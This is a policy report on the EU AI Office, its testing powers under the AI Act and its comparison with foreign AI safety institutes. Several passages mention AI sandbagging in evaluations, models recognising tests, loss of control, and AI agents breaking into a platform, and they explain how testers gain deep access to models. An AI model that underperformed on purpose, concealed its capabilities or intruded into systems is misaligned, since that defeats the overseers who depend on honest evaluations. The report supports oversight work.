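# The EU AI Office and the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, compared with the AI institutes of the United States, Korea and Japan

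## Why governments test AI, and the terms used

The European Union tests artificial intelligence through two kinds of public institution. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop the most general AI models and can demand access to those models. The EU also co-funds the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), which have no power over developers or anyone else. They are four networks of sites where developers try out AI products for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. The United States, Korea and Japan each have a national institute that works on testing advanced AI, mostly without regulatory powers.

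Governments are interested in testing AI for two main reasons. The first is that AI systems may treat individuals unfairly. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the EU's general law on AI, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. The second is that AI could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks of the most advanced models. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

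Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, for instance about evaluation results or the amount of computing used in training.

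### Three activities called testing

Suppose one company trains a large language model and sells access to it. Another company uses the model to build a triage tool for hospital emergency departments. The tool reads a nurse's intake notes and proposes the order in which doctors should see the patients. In the AI Act's terms, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the triage company is a downstream provider, and a hospital that uses the tool is a deployer. "Testing" can refer to three different things in this example.

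**Evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities.** The testers pick a harm, such as help with making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and write tasks that represent the difficult steps. They run the model on those tasks, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, because safeguards can hide what it is able to do. They also try to trick or pressure it into misbehaving, which is known as adversarial testing or red-teaming. They use the results to estimate what the model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own, and how well its safeguards work. The hospital is not involved, and there is usually no agreed pass mark.

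**Checking the product against legal requirements.** The assessor checks whether the triage tool satisfies each item on a written list. The AI Act's requirements for sensitive uses cover areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Much of the work is reading the company's documentation, including the results of its own tests. The tool either passes or fails, and it may not go on sale if it fails. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), notified bodies and national market surveillance authorities do the outside checks. Notified bodies are independent organisations with official authorisation that assess certain products before sale, and the authorities check products already on the market.

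**Some testing helps the developer find out whether the product works.** The triage company takes an unfinished version of its tool to a real or simulated emergency department to check whether it ranks patients much as experienced nurses do, copes with abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and saves time. The company asked for the trial and decides what to do about the results. The TEFs offer this kind of testing. A regulatory sandbox, in which a developer tests under a plan agreed with a public authority, is somewhere between such a trial and a legal check.

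A good result in one of these activities is weak evidence of a good result in the others. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still rank a heart attack as less urgent than a sprained ankle. The triage tool may rank patients very well but fail the legal check because its developer kept poor records. It may also pass the check but be so slow that the nurses stop using it.

### The AI Act's track for models

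The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as the triage tool. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use, and the Parliament and the Council of member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. A language model has no single use, so it is hard to classify this way.

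A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a practical test. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

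A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model trained on the same text needs about 100 billion parameters to reach 10^25 operations.

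A model that reaches the higher threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which is the legal criterion in *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is a practical measure because a company can calculate it before there is a finished model to evaluate. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The extra duties end if the Commission accepts the argument; otherwise, they count from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

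Compute is a crude measure of capability. Better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations, and a model that was among the most advanced when it crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations may be well behind two years later. The Act partly addresses both problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

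All providers of general-purpose models have the basic duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request;
- inform downstream providers about the model's capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

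The first two duties do not apply to models that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute and whose parameters are public, unless the model carries systemic risk. The duty to inform downstream providers is important to the triage company, which cannot look inside the model and depends on the model company to tell it where the model is weak. Adapting the model to hospital notes does not make the triage company a model provider because, in the European Commission's reading, an adaptation does so only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

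*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and document their adversarial testing. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. These duties are separate from any testing the AI Office does itself.

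The meaning of "standardised" is less clear here. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. Providers can follow a code of practice instead. The code helps them demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that an official EU standard would.

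### The track for AI systems

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and requires that users of some other systems, such as chatbots, be told they are dealing with AI. It leaves most systems unregulated. High-risk systems face the heaviest requirements. A system can fall into this class if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is regulated by a law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment.

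The triage tool counts as high-risk because of its use. Point 5(d) of Annex III, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems. The official examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making any clinical assessment.

But suppose the triage company adds a feature that gives clinical guidance about individual patients. The tool is then probably a medical device as well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover this overlap. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke interprets them as applying both routes at once. The guidelines were still a draft when the firm wrote, and they are not binding.

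The extra feature changes who checks the tool. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need a notified body, so the company that makes a tool for ranking patients assesses its own product. Medical-device law requires a notified body for all but the simplest devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, requires a tool in both classes to follow the procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

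### The timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of those dates.

| Date | What applies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | The model company must document a new model and, if it carries systemic risk, evaluate it |
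| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines | The Commission can act against the model company |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | An older model must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | The tool that only ranks patients must meet the requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I | AI that is a medical device must meet them |

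The high-risk rules for Annex III were due in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Marcelin noted that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

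In December 2026, therefore, the AI Act requires the model company to test its model, but the high-risk rules will not apply to the triage company's product for another year. If the triage tool is also a medical device, medical-device law already applies to it. The amended Act gives no separate date for a tool that falls under both Annex III and Annex I, so a cautious company would work towards the earlier of the two annexes' dates.

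Some tools will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If even one unit was sold before then, later units of the same model are also exempt. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### AI safety institutes

Outside the EU, governments mostly began by evaluating models and left legal duties for later or did without them. They usually work through an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI. The idea gained support at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models, and several leading AI companies agreed that governments should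 help test new models before and after release.

Britain launched the first institute at the summit, building it from a government taskforce it had set up earlier that year. Its job was to evaluate advanced AI systems, research safety and share its findings with other governments and the public. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan and Korea followed in 2024. These bodies later formed an international network. Some have since changed their names, including the British one, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

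The British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator, and most of the others took the same form. Speed was one reason, since a government can set up a technical team within months, while a new regulator generally needs a law. It was also unclear what a regulator would enforce, because the science of evaluating models was young in 2023 and there were no settled tests or limits to write into a statute. Governments also worried about driving AI companies away, and companies were more likely to invite in an institute that could not punish them.

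An institute of this kind, however, depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. The company decides which version of a model the testers see, how early they see it and whether they can switch off its safeguards. If the results are alarming, the institute can tell the company and advise its own government, but it cannot stop the release.

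## What the EU AI Office is responsible for

The European Commission set up the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the AI Act entered into force. The Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted to start preparing for it at once.

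Under the decision, the Office implements and enforces the AI Act. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe, follows AI markets and technologies, and contributes to the EU's international work on AI. Four articles of the Act set out its position:

- Article 3(47), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164*, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission. Wherever the Act mentions the AI Office, it means the Commission.
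- Under Article 64, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 64*, the Commission develops the EU's expertise in AI through the Office, and member states must facilitate the Office's work.
- Article 75 makes the Office the supervisor of certain AI systems.
- Article 88, available as activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the Office.

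Several articles added to the Act in 2026 refer to the AI Office opening investigations and imposing fines. Because of the definition in Article 3(47), these are legally acts of the Commission.

### Part of the Commission, not an agency

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and comes under that department's annual management plan. Unlike an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, it has no legal personality of its own, no director and no management board on which the member states sit. Its first officials came from the department's existing staff, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme pays for its operations.

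The Commission can reorganise the Office without new legislation. Article 88 requires it to assign the supervision of models to the Office, but does not remove its power to organise its own services.

The European Parliament seems to have wanted a more separate body. According to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), the idea of a central office came from the Parliament, and negotiators scaled it down from something closer to an agency. The post also reports that the Office's autonomy was still a sensitive subject inside the Commission when the decision was about to be adopted. It summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, so it is weak evidence about the negotiations.

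There are practical arguments for placing the Office inside the Commission instead of creating a new agency. A new agency needs a founding law and a seat, which several countries usually want to host, and has to recruit all its staff. The Commission created the Office within seven weeks of the political agreement on the AI Act. Giving strong powers to the Commission is also legally easier, because the Court of Justice's *Meroni* judgment of 1958 limits the EU institutions' freedom to give outside bodies wide discretionary powers, although later rulings relaxed this limit.

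The Commission also has experience enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest technology companies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls this the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of the DSA's rules taking effect. No case produced a fine in the first year, but in Christoph's account, platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality began to take them seriously. However, the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and could draw on years of competition cases.

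Christoph also argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed national authorities' enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This is a good reason to have a single enforcer, but an independent EU agency would also have been one.

The main objection is that the Commission is a political body. It proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements, so it may have reasons to be gentle or harsh with an AI company that are unrelated to the company's models. National market surveillance authorities should be independent, impartial and unbiased, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments or other bodies, which provides some protection. But the founding decision does not keep the commissioner responsible for the digital department out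 of the Office's cases.

The Office also has to compete with other parts of the Commission for people and money. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added a paragraph to Article 64 requiring that the Office receive adequate resources for enforcement. The paragraph applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any particular sum. Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and expects the extra duties in the Omnibus to make this worse.

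### Its tasks

The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, a task no national authority shares. It monitors whether providers follow the rules, looks out for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request changes, and the Commission can impose fines. People who work with AI companies can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and downstream providers can use a separate channel to complain about the company that supplies their model.

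The Office works with leading developers, scientists and other outside experts to draft codes and guidelines that fill in the many details the Act leaves open. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the Act's duties, taking the member states' opinion into account, and publishes the assessment. The European Parliament and Council considered formal approval unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect.

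The Office therefore organises the writing of a code, helps judge whether it is adequate, and supervises the companies that follow it. Companies benefit because they learn early what their supervisor expects. The weakness is that the Office would have to admit its own mistake if a code proved too lenient.

The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act fits with EU product laws, and guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Office must write a questionnaire to help deployers assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights.

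The Office coordinates national authorities to try to get all 27 EU countries to apply the Act in the same way. It monitors whether governments have set up these authorities, helps the authorities exchange information, and offers technical support for regulatory sandboxes.

The Office develops tools and benchmarks for evaluating AI models. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Of all the Office's work, this is the most similar to what an AI safety institute does. The Office's founding decision names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission centre that studies the algorithms of online platforms, as a partner in testing. In August 2026 the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, had become the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His remit covers innovation and adoption as well as model testing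 and evaluation.

The EU AI Office promotes the use of AI through several programmes, which are listed on the European Commission's official page for the Office, *European AI Office*. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages companies, especially small ones, to adopt AI, and the GenAI4EU initiative supports new applications in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. The Office also helps developers get access to sandboxes and real-world testing. The TEFs are part of this work to promote AI.

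The Omnibus allows the Office to run an EU-level sandbox, with priority access for small and medium-sized companies. The sandbox can admit only the kinds of AI system that the Office supervises. These come mostly from companies that develop their own models or work with the largest platforms, so priority access may help few small companies.

**International work.** The Office promotes the EU's approach abroad and helps negotiate and implement international agreements. The EU also belongs to the network that the AI safety institutes formed, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to Christoph, the members are developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation.

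### Promotion and supervision in one office

The Office has six units. Two have names that suggest supervision: Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety. The others are Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Lead Scientific Adviser and an International Affairs Adviser work alongside them. The unit names are only a rough guide to priorities, since they don't show how many people work in each unit.

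The Commission sees no contradiction in this arrangement. Its decision establishing the Office refers to a "twin objective" of promoting AI and addressing its risks, and the AI Act shares both aims. The Commission reasons that people and companies will use AI more readily if they trust it, and that rules help to create trust. The arrangement also has a practical advantage, because officials who work with developers every day are likely to understand the technology better than those who meet them only in investigations.

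Critics of such dual mandates cite the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress passed a law in 1974 to split it up. The commission's critics had argued for years that it put the industry's growth ahead of safety.

The AI Office's work of promoting companies is most likely to conflict with its work of policing them where officials have discretion, such as in deciding whether to open an investigation or accept a company's promise to improve. If a European AI model company takes part in one of the Office's programmes and then has a serious incident, officials who have presented the company as a European success may be slow to investigate. An American company could worry that the Office is policing it while promoting its competitors.

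The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This can protect companies from an overzealous Office, but it does little to protect the public if the Office never opens a case.

The Digital Omnibus shows how close the Office's roles of regulating AI and promoting it are. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the Office's official page lists it among the initiatives that promote the development and adoption of AI.

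The Commission could separate promotion from enforcement without creating an independent agency. It could decide internally to move the units that promote AI to another part of the digital department. Both sides would still answer to the same commissioner, but the staff who open investigations would no longer share a director with the staff who run the programmes.

### Who supervises what

The Office supervises every provider of a general-purpose model that the Act covers. Whether it also supervises an AI system depends on who developed the system and its underlying model, and on where the system runs. The Omnibus changed this division of responsibility, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

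| What | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems from the same company, or group of companies, as the general-purpose model they run on | AI Office, with four exceptions |
| AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| AI systems that EU institutions, bodies and agencies use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
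| All other AI systems | National authorities |

A very large online platform is one that the Commission has designated under the DSA because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data and can fine them for breaking the AI Act.

The four exceptions, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, cover areas where specialised supervision often exists already. National authorities remain responsible for:

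- AI related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The original Act gave the Office a role where one company had developed both the model and the system. The Omnibus made this role exclusive and extended it to groups of companies and the large platforms. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision.

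The Office alone supervises the providers of these systems. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers, so one product can have two supervisors.

If a national authority suspects a breach in the Office's area, it can send the Office a request setting out the relevant facts and rules. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not. The Office must also notify the national authority before it bans, restricts or recalls a system in that country. Providers of high-risk systems in the Office's area report serious incidents to the Office, which informs the national authority.

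The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for testing some systems before sale. If a high-risk system in the Office's area needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must delegate the work to a notified body. The provider pays, but the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. Few systems other than biometric ones will need such an assessment, because the Annex I exception leaves most regulated products to national authorities.

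Until the high-risk rules apply, the Office's work on AI systems mainly concerns the Act's bans and transparency rules.

### Three examples

If a company develops a language model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office supervises both. The same applies if another company in the same group developed the chatbot. Anyone can report the chatbot through the Office's complaint tool if it does not tell users that they are dealing with AI.

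If a bank puts the chatbot on its website, a national authority supervises how the bank uses it, because the bank is a deployer outside the group. If the provider developed a version that was a medical device, national authorities would supervise that version, but the Office would still supervise the model.

Some chatbots are general enough for customers to use them directly for high-risk purposes, such as ranking job applicants. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a chatbot breaks the rules, they must work with the Office to evaluate it.

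**A recruitment tool built on another company's model.** A software company licenses a language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use under Annex III. A national authority supervises the software company and the employers that use the tool, while the Office supervises the model's provider. The same division applies to the emergency department triage tool in the earlier example if it runs on another company's model.

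Suppose in 2028 the national authority suspects the tool of ranking women too low. It cannot tell whether the software company's work or the model is at fault, and the model's provider refuses to answer the authority's questions. The authority can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must then enforce access to the information and supply it within 30 days. But the Office decides which information is relevant, so the national investigation depends on the Office's judgement.

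The software company can also complain to the Office about its supplier. The European Commission requires the company to identify itself, which may deter a small company that cannot easily switch to another model.

**An AI feature inside a very large online platform.** A social network with 100 million users in the EU adds an assistant that summarises discussions. It built the assistant on another company's model. The AI Office supervises the assistant because it is part of a very large online platform. Otherwise, a national authority would supervise it, as it does the recruitment tool.

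The DSA also applies, and it already requires the network to assess and reduce the risks of its service and to undergo independent audits. Under the Omnibus, these are the starting point for assessing the assistant, and the Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion. Enforcers can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may have to ask for the same evidence twice.

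If an outside supplier provides the assistant and the network only deploys it, then on a literal reading of Article 75, the Office supervises the supplier and a national authority supervises the network as a deployer.

### The AI Board and the Scientific Panel

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor attend as observers, and the Office provides the secretariat. Marcelin cites research that describes the Board's role as limited to advice and coordination. The Board cannot settle disputes between national authorities with a binding decision, as its counterpart for data protection, the European Data Protection Board, can in some cases. Its influence comes mainly from its opinions, of which the Commission must take "utmost account" when it assesses a code of practice. An Advisory Forum of companies, civil society groups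 and academics advises the Board and the Commission.

The Scientific Panel gives the Office and national authorities access to outside experts. It can alert the Office to a dangerous model and helps develop evaluation methods. It has 60 members, the maximum under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026.

Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them from applicants to a public call, with one to three from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if there are suitable candidates. At least four fifths must be nationals of these 30 countries. A panel of 60 can therefore include at most 12 nationals of other countries, such as Britain and the United States, where many specialists in testing advanced models work.

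During their term, panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations with their CVs. The regulation sets no waiting period for people who have recently left an AI company. Together with the nationality quotas, these rules limit who can serve, and Christoph already considers the pool of independent experts who can assess the most advanced models very small.

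The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members, appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the secretariat, which also manages conflicts of interest. Members may start work on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them fees only for tasks the Office has requested. Member states that call on the experts may also have to pay for their advice.

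### The national authorities

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and many governments have been slow to set up these authorities. Each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025 and, if it chose several, name one as the single point of contact. The Commission's official list had contact points for eight countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The designations in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited final adoption. The entries for Germany, France and Poland, three of the EU's five most populous countries, were empty.

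The list may understate progress, because a government can prepare an authority before the European Commission publishes its name. But there are real delays, and when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission was still stressing that states needed to designate their authorities and fund them properly.

The contact points are very different organisations. Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection authority, Lithuania its communications regulator, Luxembourg its data protection commission and Ireland a government minister. They will bring different expertise and priorities to the same law, and a consumer authority may well assess a recruitment tool differently from a cybersecurity agency. Marcelin reports that researchers worry the Act's largely decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement.

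If a country has no working authority, the AI Office still has no right to supervise the recruitment tool there, because Article 75 limits its role to the systems described above. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against the government, but these usually take years and may end in the Court of Justice.

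## How the AI Office can inspect and test a model

An imagined case helps to explain how the AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models work together, from the first suspicion to a fine.

Suppose an American company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion releases a language model in the EU in September 2026. The model carries systemic risk, and the company follows the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Before the release, its staff tested whether the model could break into a corporate computer network and concluded that it could only with an expert's help. In January 2027, two members of the Scientific Panel give the public version better software tools, and it breaks into a test network on its own.

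### What the company must test itself

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the company should carry out the evaluations that Article 55 requires, especially before it first places the model on the market. It may use its own staff or independent testers. Under Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that does not follow the code of practice must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

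The testing commitments are in the code's safety and security chapter, which is available online as the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

During development, the company runs quick and often automated evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, for instance whenever training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it must complete a full assessment:

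1. It identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. It analyses each risk, partly by running model evaluations.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. It normally defines tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows a safety margin. The company in the example might set a tier at "breaks into a corporate network without expert help" and conclude that its model has not reached that tier. The code gives no figures that the Office could use to check whether the tier is set at the right level.

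The code is stricter about how hard the testers must try. A model often performs much better with good instructions, more computing power and suitable software tools. Testers call the effort to bring out its full ability "elicitation". The company's elicitation must at least match the skills of the attackers it is worried about and the tools that customers are likely to use. The company must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The imagined company seems to have failed at elicitation, because two outsiders got more out of the model than its own staff did.

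Testers need adequate access, time and computing power. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Access can include the model's written reasoning, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The company must normally use independent outside evaluators too. It can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. The company chooses the evaluators and largely decides what they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They also object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this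 means in practice.

The company must send the Office a Model Report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided it sends a shorter interim version. The Office does not approve the model before release.

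After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. It may not take legal action against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow the code's rules. If the company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to report this to the Office. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The break-in on the test network harmed nobody, so the company has no incident to report. But it must update its Model Report, because the finding undermines its reasons for considering the model safe.

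### The alert

The company does not update the report, and the two panel members ask their colleagues to send the Office a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact point at the company.

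A simple majority of all the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes. This protects companies from an alert based on one expert's opinion, but few of the 60 are likely to be specialists in network intrusion, and the others have to read the evidence before they can vote.

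The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board. It does not have to act on an alert, and it can start a case without one. An incident report, a whistleblower or a complaint from a downstream provider could also prompt a case.

### The request for information

The Commission now asks for the records of the company's network tests. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the documentation that the company must already keep, and any additional information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong answer. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August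 2026.

A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model is safe.

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before it requests information, access or changes to the model. It also has less formal conversations, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to start with these and may use its formal powers if they do not resolve its concerns. A conversation can clear up a misunderstanding in days, and a company may be more open if it does not expect a fine. But the AI Act sets no fixed time limit for either kind of dialogue, and the model normally stays on sale while the two sides talk.

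In the imagined case, the records show that the company's testers used basic tools and stopped each attempt after an hour. The company replies that real attackers would do no better. The Office cannot settle this disagreement from documents, so it decides to test the model.

### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it has requested is not enough. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the most capable class, in particular after a qualified alert. Both grounds apply to the imagined company. The Office must consult the AI Board first but does not need the Board's consent.

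Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lists much deeper kinds of access:

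- the model's weights (its parameters);
- the computers and software that run it;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it;
- internal access, which can include everything the company's own employees can reach.

Testers can find out much more with a model's weights than through an API. Through an API, they see only the model's answers, and a refusal does not tell them whether the model could do what they asked. With the weights, they can retrain the model until it stops refusing and study its activations for signs that it recognises a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, gives an example of what limited access can miss. METR, which evaluates AI models, warned that its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 model were not robust to sandbagging.

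The Commission cannot demand all of this in every case, because the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify requesting the weights in a case about a company's copyright policy. In the network case, it could reasonably ask for a version without safeguards and for the model's written reasoning.

The Commission must specify in its decision the access it wants and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Testers may need hundreds of attempts to measure how often a model succeeds at a difficult task, and a slow connection could make that impossible. The company may not impose technical or other restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

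The regulation leaves open whether the testers receive a copy of the weights or work on the company's own computers. A copy would give them more freedom but would also create another place from which somebody could steal the model.

The Commission can order the company to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's testers, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the company could read the test tasks and train the model to refuse only those, without protecting against similar requests. It could also work out what the Office suspects. But logs help a company notice intruders, and outsiders with employee-level access are a security risk. A sensible order would probably stop the company from logging the content of the tests but let it record who connected and when.

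### Who carries out the tests

The Office's own staff can run the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. It can find them through a public call, keep a standing list for later cases, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use the EU's procurement procedures.

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and have adequate information security.

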